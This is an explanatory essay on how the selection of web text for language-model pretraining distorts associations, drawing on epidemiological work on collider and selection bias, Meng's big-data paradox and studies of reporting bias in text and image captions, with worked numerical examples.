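# How the selection of web text creates misleading associations in language models

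## Web text as a selected sample

A large language model is a statistical model of text. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, it learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it by adjusting its internal numbers. The enormous collection of documents it learns from is called the pretraining corpus. Such corpora mix sources such as books, code and forums (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, 2026), and pages copied from the open web usually make up much of the mixture. Most of what a freshly pretrained model gets right or wrong about kitchens, diseases or life in Mali comes from its pretraining corpus.

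The documents are a non-random sample of something larger. For a kitchen fire in a small town to affect a language model, someone has to write about it and publish the text where the public can reach it. Most writing about kitchen fires stays in private messages and insurance forms. A crawler, a program that moves from page to page and saves copies, then has to fetch the page. Finally, developers filter out pages that are in unwanted languages, contain forbidden words, nearly duplicate other pages, or score badly on some measure of quality, and they turn only the remaining text into tokens.

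Write S = 1 for the event that a text ends up in the corpus and S = 0 for the event that it does not. The chance of S = 1 is then a product with one factor per stage:

P(S = 1) = P(written) × P(published | written) × P(crawled | published) × P(kept | crawled)

Each factor is a pass rate, the probability that a text with given properties survives that stage, and it differs between kinds of text. Frauen and colleagues give examples from filtering: toxicity filters may remove a disproportionate amount of dialect, a preference for English may shift the mix of topics, and removing duplicates may change how often a fact appears. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) proposes selecting training pages by their position in the web's network of links, but warns that this could underrepresent regions with sparsely linked sites, because linking habits reflect commercial incentives, the demographics of languages and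 the history of the web.

In most of these cases, some kind of text is underrepresented. Selection can also create misleading associations, which are harder to see. Two properties that both affect whether a text survives can become associated in the corpus even if they are unrelated in the world. Epidemiologists have debated this problem for eighty years and have the best vocabulary for it.

### Who got a COVID-19 test

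COVID-19 tests were scarce in Britain in early 2020. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the situation by supposing that every test went either to a front-line health worker or to a member of the public ill enough to need a hospital. It also assumes that health workers get worse COVID-19 than other people, because their work exposes them to more virus. Yet someone who compared the two groups in the test records would find the opposite, because the records include health workers in every state of health but only those other people who were severely ill.

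This thought experiment is not evidence about actual health workers, but a similar pattern has appeared in real data. Griffith and colleagues describe an analysis of a British symptom-tracking app in which people taking ACE inhibitors (blood-pressure drugs) were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection. Among users who had taken a test, the association reversed, but too weakly to count as evidence that the drugs were protective. The app's researchers found that non-random participation was enough to explain the doubling.

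A causal diagram shows where the trouble comes from. In such a drawing arrows run from causes to effects, and a missing arrow states that there is no direct effect. The part that matters here is:

health worker → tested ← severe symptoms

"Tested" is a collider, a common effect of two variables, so named because the arrows from both variables meet at it in a causal diagram. Studying only people who were tested holds the collider fixed. Within that group, learning that a person is not a health worker reveals that they were tested for the other reason. The resulting distortion is called collider bias. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two coins and a bell that rings if either coin lands heads. Someone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads, even though neither toss influenced the other.

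A confounder, unlike a collider, is a common cause of two variables. Age could be one in this example. Health workers are of working age, and younger people tend to have milder COVID-19, so health workers might look protected even in a perfect census of the whole country. Researchers usually correct for a confounder by holding it fixed, here by comparing people of the same age. Holding a collider fixed creates the misleading association instead of removing it.

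The idea goes back to a 1946 paper by the statistician Joseph Berkson, *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, which pointed out that two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients if each disease affects the chance of admission. In the simplest case the association is negative, but *Beyond Berkson* (2025) shows that a third disease can make it positive.

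### One structure behind many biases

Researchers long used the term "selection bias" for a range of separate problems, including volunteers who are healthier than average, patients who drop out of trials, and badly chosen comparison groups. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) argued that these problems all have the same causal structure, and proposed to define the term by it. On their definition, selection bias arises when a study holds fixed a common effect of two variables. One is the exposure (the supposed cause under study) or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome.

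Selection can create an association between two variables even when neither affects who is selected, if a cause of each one does. Hernán and colleagues imagine a study of firefighters that asks whether physical activity affects heart disease, in a world where it does not. A taste for physical activity makes people both more active and more likely to become firefighters. Their parents' social position also affects whether they become firefighters and, through childhood diet, their risk of heart disease. Activity and heart disease are therefore associated among firefighters, even though neither influences who becomes one. Epidemiologists call this M-bias, after the shape of its causal diagram.

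M-bias matters for text because the words on a page are often mere symptoms of whatever got the page written. McMilin (2022), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, applies the structure to Wikipedia. Access to the resources that get a person written about may have depended heavily on gender in the past, and less so in recent decades. Period and gender then both affect selection. Period also affects which dates appear in a text, and gender affects which pronouns appear:

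date in the text ← period → selected ← gender → pronoun

So a model filling the gap in "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" could lean towards "he" for early dates, although there were about as many teenage girls as boys in 1953. McMilin offers this as a plausible mechanism. The experiments measure language models, not the history of Wikipedia's coverage.

Hernán and colleagues also distinguish associations that come from causal structure from those produced by chance. Chance associations shrink as the sample grows, whereas structural ones stay the same size. A corpus ten times larger, gathered in the same way, would therefore contain the same distortion with less noise around it.

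### Selection without a collider

Several epidemiologists think the structural definition leaves out a kind of selection bias that doesn't require a collider. Suppose a treatment for back pain helps 40 in every 100 people under fifty and 10 in every 100 people over fifty. If the population contains equal numbers of both, the treatment helps 25 in 100 overall. Suppose also that younger people write 80% of the posts about back pain, and that people post whether or not the treatment worked. Anyone who tallied the posts would conclude that the treatment helps 34 in 100. This estimate is too high because the treatment helps younger people more often and they are overrepresented in the posts.

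Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, notes that the structural definition covers only biases that could arise even if the exposure had no effect. It therefore excludes the back-pain error, because if the treatment worked for nobody, the posts would correctly show that. An older definition includes the error, since it counts any systematic difference between the association in the sample and the association in the population eligible for it as selection bias. In 2022 Lu and colleagues proposed a definition that includes both kinds of bias. As Mathur and Shpitser (2024) explain in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, "type 1" bias makes an estimate wrong even about the people in the sample, and colliders are a typical source. With "type 2" bias, the estimate is right about the sample but wrong about everybody else. Mathur and Shpitser add that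 the informal rules Lu and colleagues gave for spotting each type in a diagram seem to fail for certain diagrams.

Kenah's own definition aims to cover both kinds at once. It uses potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to the same person under each possible exposure, and it comes in a strict version for studies of cause and effect and a looser one for studies that only describe associations. A language model is closer to the second case, because next-token prediction rewards any usable association, causal or otherwise. For an association between X and Y, given some set C of measured characteristics, Kenah's descriptive version finds no selection bias if at least one of two conditions holds:

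- S is independent of Y, given X and C.
- S is independent of X, given Y and C.

In the back-pain example, C is age. Within each age group, posting does not depend on relief, so the first condition holds and the posts are accurate for each group. Only the overall figure is inaccurate. If only the second condition holds, the sample still gives the right odds ratio (the odds of Y with X, divided by the odds of Y without X), but the probabilities may be wrong.

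The name "collider bias" has also been criticized as too narrow. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) points out that holding a variable fixed can produce correlations between things that are connected only by logic, not by causes, as in mathematics. The criticism is fair, but it matters little for web text, because a page's properties do cause a filter to drop it.

### Missing text and distorted associations

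Let X be the part of a text that a model has in front of it and Y the part it must predict. As McMilin puts it, a model that trains on a selected sample learns P(Y | X, S) in place of P(Y | X). Bayes' rule gives the relation between the two:

P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X)

The fraction on the right divides the pass rate of texts that have both X and Y by the pass rate of all texts that have X. If passing depends only on X, the fraction equals one and the corpus gives the right P(Y | X), no matter how rare selection has made X.

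A corpus might contain a thousand pages in some dialect, half about football and half about law. One filter drops every second dialect page regardless of subject. Another keeps 10% of the football pages and 90% of the law pages. Both leave five hundred pages, so an audit that counts dialect pages would find in either case that the dialect had lost half its text. But half of the pages left by the first filter are still about law, while nine in ten of those left by the second are. The second corpus would therefore give a model good statistical grounds for predicting legal content whenever the dialect appears.

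Papers do not always distinguish these two outcomes. Frauen and colleagues use "selection bias" for the loss of dialect itself. *Causality matters in medical imaging* uses the term more narrowly, for selection that depends on both the input and the label that a system has to predict. When selection depends only on the label, the paper calls the result "prevalence shift".

Medical cohorts show that selection can distort the associations in a sample as well as the share of people with each trait. UK Biobank, a British health study, invited about nine million people and recruited about half a million. Munafò and colleagues report that 11% of its participants smoke, against 19% of the general population. Many researchers who accept that such a sample gets the share of smokers wrong have still assumed that the associations inside it are sound. Munafò and colleagues tested that assumption in a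 birth cohort from the south-west of England. In the full cohort, a genetic score for smoking had no association with whether the mother had a degree (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no association). In a smaller sub-study of families with enough DNA samples, the odds ratio was 1.20. The sub-study was less likely to include women who had ever smoked and more likely to include women with degrees.

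The score was no higher or lower among women in the sub-study than in the rest of the cohort, so a check on whether the sub-study represented the score fairly would have found no problem. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sub-study analysis had just 791 women and its margin of error (1.02 to 1.41) overlaps with that of the full cohort (0.95 to 1.08). But the shift is in the direction expected from the selection.

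### Spurious with respect to what

People who work on language models call many of these unwanted associations "spurious", usually without defining the word. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares two proposed definitions using the task of classifying restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Under the first, from Gardner and colleagues (2021), a single word is spuriously correlated with the label unless every label is equally likely given that word. This definition makes the link between "amazing" and a positive review as spurious as a link between "pizza" and a positive review, because context can reverse either one.

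Under the second definition, which is causal, a word's correlation with a label is spurious if changing the word would not change the label. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, so the correlation with "pizza" is spurious. The correlation with "amazing" is not spurious, because replacing that word with "greasy" makes the review negative.

Eisenstein shows that the two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose half of all positive reviews use a negation ("wasn't disappointing"), and so do half of all negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). Then neither the negation nor the adjective predicts by itself whether a review is positive, yet changing either one reverses the review's meaning. Eisenstein concludes that no definition of "spurious" is meaningful without knowledge of the subject.

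The most important thing to specify for a selected corpus is the target population, meaning the people, events or texts about which a conclusion is meant to hold. An association in the corpus is spurious if it does not hold in that population. Suppose diners post about pizza only when it was superb, and about sushi mostly when it made them ill. The link between pizza and praise is then spurious for meals eaten but accurate for reviews posted. McMilin makes the same distinction. Cows often stand on grass, so a model that connects the two has learned something true of the world, whereas a link between gender and the year 1953 has no counterpart among people alive then.

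Under this definition, a non-causal association is not always spurious. For example, people who carry matches get more lung cancer, because smokers carry matches. That association would be spurious under the causal definition, but it is not spurious relative to the general population, because it holds there. A program that only has to guess who is at risk may as well use it.

The training objective is to predict the corpus, so a model that reproduces P(Y | X, S = 1) has met it. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that collider bias can even improve predictions, as long as the new cases went through the same selection as the training data. A model that predicts test results from London records should do well in the north-east of England if both places chose whom to test in the same way. It will do worse at predicting who has COVID-19 among people who were never tested.

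Most questions people ask a language model are of the second kind. Someone who asks whether health workers get worse COVID-19 wants to know about health workers, not about which sentences on the subject would remain after a crawl and four filters. One exception is an autocomplete tool for restaurant reviews, which should predict praise after "the pizza was". The same model may also run a tool that reports what a restaurant's customers enjoyed, and that tool should not make the same prediction.

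## When selection creates, hides or reverses an association

For two yes-or-no properties of a text, A and B, four pass rates determine how selection distorts the association between them. Sort the texts of the target population into four cells. Write n₁₁ for the number with both properties, n₁₀ for the number with A only, n₀₁ for the number with B only and n₀₀ for the number with neither. The odds of B are n₁₁/n₁₀ among texts with A and n₀₁/n₀₀ among texts without it, so the odds ratio is:

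odds ratio in the population = (n₁₁ × n₀₀) / (n₁₀ × n₀₁)

A value above one means that A and B tend to go together. Selection multiplies each cell by that cell's own pass rate, so that on average r₁₁n₁₁ texts with both properties survive, r₁₀n₁₀ texts with A only, and so on. Putting the survivors into the same formula gives:

odds ratio in the corpus = odds ratio in the population × (r₁₁ × r₀₀) / (r₁₀ × r₀₁)

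The last fraction is the cross ratio of pass rates. If it equals one, the corpus has the right odds ratio.

Epidemiologists have known this for decades. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, prove the formula briefly but list it as "Result 0", ahead of their own results. Chin, Foxman and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for viral co-infection studies in human populations*, call the cross ratio the "selection bias factor", a name they take from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, call the same ratio the "selection bias odds ratio" and divide an observed odds ratio by it to get a corrected one.

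The cross ratio contains no n, so it doesn't depend on how common either property is. It also doesn't depend on how strict the selection is overall, because multiplying all four pass rates by the same number leaves it unchanged. A filter that drops 99% of pages can therefore preserve an association that a filter keeping most pages might destroy.

### Polished pages and accurate pages

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 web pages, half have polished prose, half are factually accurate, and the two properties are independent, so each of the four combinations has 2,500 pages. A filter keeps 5% of the pages with neither property, 45% of those with exactly one and 85% of those with both. That leaves 2,125 pages that are polished and accurate, 1,125 that are only polished, 1,125 that are only accurate and 125 that are neither.

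In this corpus, unpolished prose is a sign that a page is accurate. Of the 1,250 unpolished pages, 90% are accurate, compared with 65% of the 3,250 polished pages. The odds ratio among all 10,000 pages was one, so the odds ratio in the corpus equals the cross ratio, (0.85 × 0.05) / (0.45 × 0.45), or 0.21.

Polished pages are more likely to pass the filter than unpolished ones, whether or not they are accurate. The filter also raises the share of accurate pages from half to 72%. But accuracy makes a much larger difference, proportionally, to an unpolished page. It raises that page's chance of passing ninefold, from 5% to 45%, but not quite twofold for a polished page, from 45% to 85%. The unpolished pages that pass are therefore mostly accurate.

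Other pass rates give other results, even if the filter still favours both properties:

| Pass rate with neither, one, both | Cross ratio | Accurate among polished pages | Accurate among unpolished pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.45, 0.85 | 0.21 | 65% | 90% |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.80 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 | 4 | 89% | 67% |

With pass rates of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.80, accurate pages are four times as likely to survive as inaccurate ones, whether or not they are polished, so the filter creates no association between polish and accuracy. But it distorts the share of accurate pages more than the 0.45 filter does, raising it from half of the original pages to 80% of the corpus. An audit that compared only these shares would rank the two filters in the wrong order.

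Suppose a page's chance of entering the corpus is 0.05 if it is neither polished nor accurate, 0.10 if it is only one of these, and 0.80 if it is both. Accuracy then doubles an unpolished page's chance but multiplies a polished page's chance by eight. If polish and accuracy are unrelated on the web, they will be positively associated in the corpus, with an odds ratio of four. Something like this could happen if people linked only to pages that were both polished and accurate, and a crawler found most pages by following links.

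The pass rate for pages with neither property affects the cross ratio as much as any other, though these pages are easy to overlook because few of them survive. Chin and colleagues make this point about clinics, where people with neither of two viruses seldom turn up. If the filter that left no association passed only 1% of pages with neither property instead of 5%, with the other pass rates unchanged, the corpus would lose 100 of its 3,125 pages. The cross ratio would fall from 1 to 0.2, and the share of unpolished pages that are accurate would rise from 80% to 95%. The example of the two coins and the bell is the limiting case. If heads is the property, the pass rate is 0 when neither coin shows heads and 1 for the other three outcomes, so the cross ratio is zero.

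### Which way the distortion goes

The filter with pass rates of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.85 adds 40 percentage points for each property, whatever the other one is. It seems natural to call such a filter even-handed. But take any filter that starts from a base rate p and adds a for one property and b for the other. As Jiang and Ding show, its cross ratio is:

1 − ab / ((p + a)(p + b))

If a and b are both positive or both negative, this is less than one, and selection lowers the association. If one property helps and the other hurts, selection raises it. Suppose a filter keeps 50% of ordinary pages, and polish raises a page's chance of being kept by 30 percentage points while medical vocabulary lowers it by 30. If half of the pages on every subject were polished before filtering, 71% of the surviving medical pages would be polished, compared with 62% of the others. A reader could mistake this for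 evidence that doctors write better than other people. Jiang and Ding prove that selection shifts the association in the same directions if each property multiplies the odds of survival by a fixed factor, as in many statistical classifiers.

Percentage points can mislead if the two properties reinforce each other. The filter with pass rates of 0.05 for neither property, 0.20 for either one and 0.80 for both adds 15 points for one property and 75 for both, but it creates no association because each property multiplies the pass rate by four. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) shows that the sign of the distortion depends only on how the effects multiply. The distortion is positive if having both properties multiplies the pass rate by more than the product of the two separate factors, and negative if it multiplies the rate by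 less.

Selection creates a positive association in one example from Berkson's hospital paper, although people usually remember the paper for negative ones. In the example, which Nguyen and colleagues rework, the population is ten million, and 3% of people have an inflamed gallbladder both among those with diabetes and among those without it. The chance of entering the hospital sample is 0.41% for people with neither condition, 0.56% for those with diabetes only, 0.45% for those with an inflamed gallbladder only and 0.93% for those with both. In the sample, 4.9% of people with diabetes have an inflamed gallbladder, compared with 3.3% of the other patients, an odds ratio of about 1.5.

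Rejected texts have distorted associations too, sometimes in the same direction as in the kept texts. The filter that adds 40 points for each property discards 5,500 pages. Among these, 21% of the polished pages are accurate, compared with 37% of the unpolished ones. Polished pages are therefore less likely to be accurate in both the corpus and the discard pile, although polish and accuracy are unrelated across all the pages. This is possible because a larger share of pages are accurate in the corpus than in the discard pile, and the filter kept most polished pages but discarded most unpolished ones. Comparing the kept and discarded pages would not reveal the distortion, because both show roughly the same association.

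### Hiding and reversing real associations

If A and B are already related in the population, selection multiplies their odds ratio by the cross ratio. Suppose that good writers also check their facts, so that 60% of polished pages and 40% of unpolished ones are accurate, an odds ratio of 2.25. The filter that adds 40 points for each property has a cross ratio of 0.21, which lowers the odds ratio to 0.47. In the corpus, 74% of polished pages and 86% of unpolished ones are accurate, so the association is reversed.

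The same filter could instead hide a stronger association between polish and accuracy. If 69% of polished pages and 31% of unpolished pages were accurate before filtering, about 80% of the pages kept in each group would be accurate. The corpus would then not show that polished pages are more often accurate, which is one of the more useful facts about web pages, and searching it for suspicious associations would not reveal the loss.

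When there is a real association, the formula is exact only for odds ratios, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Differences in percentages can change even if the cross ratio is one, which matters for language models because they learn probabilities. The filter with pass rates of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.80 preserves the odds ratio of 2.25, but it raises the accuracy figures from 60% and 40% to 86% and 73%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 13.

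Medical data give some indication of how large the effect is in practice. In the British symptom app, the odds ratio between ACE inhibitors and reported infection was above four in an early, smaller release of the data and about two in a later one. Griffith and colleagues regard differences in who was selected as the simplest explanation. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* compares a full data set with the people in it who agreed to have their health records linked, and finds a smaller effect. Smokers were less likely to have had a proctoscopic examination (an inspection of the rectum), with an odds ratio of 0.69 in the full data and 0.76 among those who agreed, a cross ratio of only 1.1. Selection on both properties may therefore distort an association only slightly, and a worked example with round numbers does not show how large the distortion typically is.

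Usually nobody has the full data. The corpus gives only the product of the population's odds ratio and the cross ratio, which isn't enough to determine either one. Chin and colleagues describe this ambiguity for patients with respiratory symptoms. If two viruses turn up together unusually often in a clinic, we can't tell from the clinic's records whether they also occur together unusually often in the population, or are unrelated but much more likely to make people ill in combination.

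Knowing the direction of selection can still help. Jiang and Ding discuss a study that found an odds ratio of 1.42 between sudden infant death and the mother's use of antibiotics during pregnancy. If antibiotic use and infant death each made a family more likely to enter the study, and did not reinforce each other's effect on entry, then selection could not have raised the odds ratio, and the true figure would be at least 1.42, random error aside. This argument does not require numerical pass rates, but it does require enough knowledge of recruitment to defend both assumptions.

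### Chains of stages

A page's overall pass rate is the product of its pass rates at each stage, so the stages' cross ratios also multiply. Five stages with a cross ratio of 0.8 each, which is not alarming by itself, have a combined cross ratio of 0.33. Distortions can also offset each other. If pages had to pass both the filter with a cross ratio of 0.21 and the one with a cross ratio of 4, the combined cross ratio would be 0.84.

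A stage that depends on only one of the two properties has a cross ratio of exactly one. Suppose one filter keeps 80% of polished pages and 20% of unpolished ones, regardless of accuracy, and another keeps every accurate page and 25% of inaccurate ones, regardless of polish. Applied together in either order, they keep 5% of pages with neither property, 20% of pages with only one, and 80% of pages with both. Each filter changes the make-up of the corpus a great deal, but neither creates an association between polish and accuracy.

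Now suppose that a single filter gives points for both properties and selects pages by their total. A page can then pass with errors if it is polished, or with bad prose if it is accurate, which creates the negative association. Two separate filters and one combined score can therefore have quite different effects on what a model learns, even though a developer who wants polished, accurate pages might see little difference between them. Quality classifiers generally reduce many features of a page to one score, so they are an obvious place to look for this effect.

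The rule for separate stages holds only if each stage's pass rates depend on just one of the properties among the texts that reach it. A filter can fail this condition even if its code checks only one of them. Suppose half of the 10,000 pages come from famous sites, and two filters pass all of those. From other sites, the first filter drops all unpolished pages and the second drops all inaccurate ones. Every page that is both polished and accurate survives, as does half of each other cell, so the cross ratio is (1 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5), or 2. In the resulting corpus, 67% of polished pages are accurate, compared with 50% of unpolished ones.

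Neither filter checks both polish and accuracy. But by the time pages reach the accuracy filter, all the unpolished ones are from famous sites, whose pages pass even with errors, while half of the polished ones are from ordinary sites, whose pages are removed if they contain errors. The accuracy filter's pass rates therefore depend on polish, because both filters also use a third property, fame. Checking each filter's rules separately would not reveal this. To find it, one has to measure what happens to each kind of page over the whole chain, or know which other properties the filters both use.

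### Why more text does not help

Collecting more text in the same way leaves the cross ratio where it was. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact account of what the size of a sample can and cannot do when the goal is to estimate an average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the sample average minus the population average. Here f is the share of the population that the sample covers, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between the quantity and S, which here marks membership in the sample.

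The formula follows because the error equals the covariance between S and the quantity, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, here σ and the standard deviation of S. Since S is one for a share f of the population and zero for the rest, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives the square root in the formula. The derivation assumes that the recorded values are true, but nothing about how the sample came about.

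In a simple random sample, ρ is typically around one divided by the square root of the population's size, which is less than 0.0001 for the roughly 230 million Americans who were eligible to vote in 2016. When people choose for themselves whether to answer a poll, nothing keeps the correlation that small. Using a large survey of the 2016 presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump.

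Meng then imagined a pool of all the polls before the election, covering 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million answers. If half of the population supports Trump, a correlation of −0.005 means that about 0.95% of his supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered. The formula gives an error of 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, so the pool would put his support at 47.5%. A random sample of 400 people typically has an error of about the same size, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones.

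The small sample would at least have a realistic margin of error, about five points either way. The usual calculation for 2.3 million answers gives a margin of less than a tenth of a point, so a pollster who believed it would be almost certain of a wrong number. Meng sums this up as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If both the population and the sample doubled and ρ stayed the same, f and the actual error would not change, but the margin of error would shrink further.

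Statisticians could test this on real surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because official records supplied the right answer. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined two large American surveys from the first half of 2021 in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. By May, a survey run through Facebook with 250,000 answers a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with 75,000 answers per wave was 14 points too high, according to Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* (2021). Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* that a typical week of the Facebook survey gave about as much information as 15 random answers. Some of the error may have come from people who answered falsely because they were embarrassed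 to be unvaccinated, and Meng's formula would wrongly count that part as selection error.

Yang and colleagues also extended the formula from averages to differences between groups. Among people who gave their gender, a week of answers estimated the overall vaccination rate about as accurately as a random sample of 7 people would, but it estimated the gap between women and men about as accurately as a random sample of 2,000. In the survey, women's rate was 5 points higher than men's, compared with 7 points in the official figures. The survey overestimated the rate for both sexes, so most of the error cancelled in the subtraction. A sample can therefore give a tolerable estimate of an association even when it is nearly useless for estimating a level.

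Conversely, a filter can create an association without changing how common either property is. Suppose it keeps 20% of pages with neither property, 80% of those with exactly one and 20% of those with both. From the same 10,000 pages, it keeps 5,000, of which half are polished and half are accurate, just as in the population. Meng's ρ is zero for both properties, and an audit of either share would find no bias. But only 20% of the polished pages in the corpus are accurate, compared with 80% of the unpolished ones.

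Meng's formula does reveal the problem if we average whether a page is both polished *and* accurate. Both are true of 25% of pages in the population but only 10% in the corpus, and ρ is −0.35. These figures would be the same if the population had ten million pages instead of ten thousand.

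## What gets written, published and crawled

Selection begins when people decide what to write down, before developers filter the text. Because people keep no record of what they leave out, the early stages of selection are hard to measure. Researchers have mostly measured them where an outside source shows what there was to write about, such as accident statistics or the photograph that a caption describes.

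### Leaving out the obvious

Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears about four times as often as "breathed", and people are described as late fifteen times as often as on time. A program that extracted general facts from books, news and blogs found the statement that people can have eyes more than 900,000 times, but the same statement about spleens only about 1,600 times. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) presents counts like these as a warning to researchers who treated the frequency of a statement as a measure of its truth.

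Gordon and Van Durme trace reporting bias to two habits. Writers follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the reader needs and no more. Readers already know that people have two legs, so a writer mentions the number only when someone has one leg. Writers also choose what matters to people. A report on a forest fire lists the houses destroyed but not the chipmunks killed. Even an unusual fact seldom gets into print if it is trivial, like a scratch on someone's left arm, so whether a fact is written down depends on both how unusual and how important it is.

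Crashes show how large the effect can be. The accident figures in this table are for the United States in 2006, and the mentions come from the web text:

| | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 390,000 | 4.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Motorcycle | 120,000 | 101,000 | 270,000 |
| Aeroplane | 80 million | 83 | 600,000 |

The web text covers more years and countries than the accident figures, so dividing mentions by crashes does not give a true pass rate, but it still allows a useful comparison between vehicles. There are about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. Anyone who judged danger by mentions per mile travelled would conclude that planes are four times as dangerous as motorcycles, but motorcycles crash about 650 times as often per mile. The order reverses because whether an event reaches the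 web text depends on the vehicle and the outcome together. If people wrote as readily about safe landings as about crashes, their interest in planes would make planes come up more often without making them seem more dangerous.

Citizenship and birthplace are an even clearer case of joint dependence. A writer who has called someone Canadian is unlikely to add that they were born in Canada, but may well describe "an Egyptian-born Canadian". Suppose a population has 5,000 Canadian and 5,000 Egyptian citizens, and 90% of each group were born in their country of citizenship and the rest in the other country. Suppose writers state both facts for 5% of the people whose birthplace matches their citizenship and for 60% of the others. Writers will then state both facts for 525 people from each group. Of the Canadians among them, 43% were born in Canada, compared with 57% of the Egyptians. The cross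 ratio of pass rates is 0.007, which is small enough to reverse a very strong association. Each citizenship and each birthplace still accounts for half of the people described, as in the population, so checking only those shares would not reveal the reversal.

Text does convey obvious facts, but often indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, a system could learn more from such sentences than from counting explicit statements.

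### Whether language models know the obvious

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, complete sentences such as "The person is ___". They compared each model's scores for different verbs with American statistics on how often people do those things in a lifetime. Overall, the models' scores were further from the real frequencies than counts of the verbs in web text were. The models did better than the counts on some frequent actions, including blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. BERT overestimated dying, perhaps because it was trained partly on Wikipedia, where many articles describe dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated being murdered or arrested.

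A weakness of this comparison is that a model's scores are not frequencies, as Shwartz and Choi acknowledge. A model could give "The person is breathing" a low score because it is an odd thing to write, and still answer correctly if asked whether people breathe.

Colours raise a different problem, because text is an unreliable source of the right answer. Shwartz and Choi trained BERT and RoBERTa further on more than a million Wikipedia sentences that mention a colour, and the models' accuracy at filling in a missing colour rose from around 50% to around 70%. But writers seldom call a banana yellow, and in those sentences bananas are most often green. After the extra training, the larger versions of both models gave green as their first guess for the colour of a tasty banana. The higher accuracy therefore reflects better prediction of Wikipedia's text, not necessarily better knowledge of what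 objects look like. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) avoids the problem by comparing text with colour judgments taken directly from people. The text matched those judgments worst for objects with a single typical colour, which are the objects whose colour writers have least reason to mention.

Larger models do better. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked the much bigger models PaLM and GPT-3 about typical colours. They concluded that very large models can overcome some of the reporting bias that comes from which words appear close together, even when trained only on text. This improvement may not extend to everything people leave unsaid. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models separated impossible events from possible ones better than they separated unlikely events from likely ones. Reporting bias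 would explain this, because people write a lot about unlikely events and hardly ever describe impossible ones.

### What captions omit

Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures, where omissions are easier to study because the picture shows what the writer could have mentioned. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that captions tend to omit four kinds of information: where things are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. Ordinary conversational habits explain each omission. For example, someone captioning a photograph of a dog and a cat has no reason to write that there are no parrots, and writing "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six of them.

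To check this, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of captions for words such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then read 100 matches of each kind in each collection to estimate how many were genuine, since "under" in a caption like "jeans under $25" refers to price, not position. In LAION, which holds about two billion captions from web pages, an estimated 0.1% of captions expressed a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% an order in time and 1.7% a count. By comparison, the single word "black" appears in 3.2%.

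The researchers then tested OpenCLIP, a family of models that learn from LAION to match pictures with captions. The largest model did much better than a small one only at counting, the commonest of the four kinds in LAION:

| | Guessing | Small model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 25% | 31% | 28% |
| Negation | 25% | 12% | 13% |
| Before or after | 50% | 59% | 52% |
| Counting | 11% | 43% | 59% |

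Adding training data had similar results. Captions translated from other languages lowered the small model's scores on everything except negation, and its counting score fell to 23%. Kamath and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that OpenCLIP would need an impossible amount of computing power to reach human performance.

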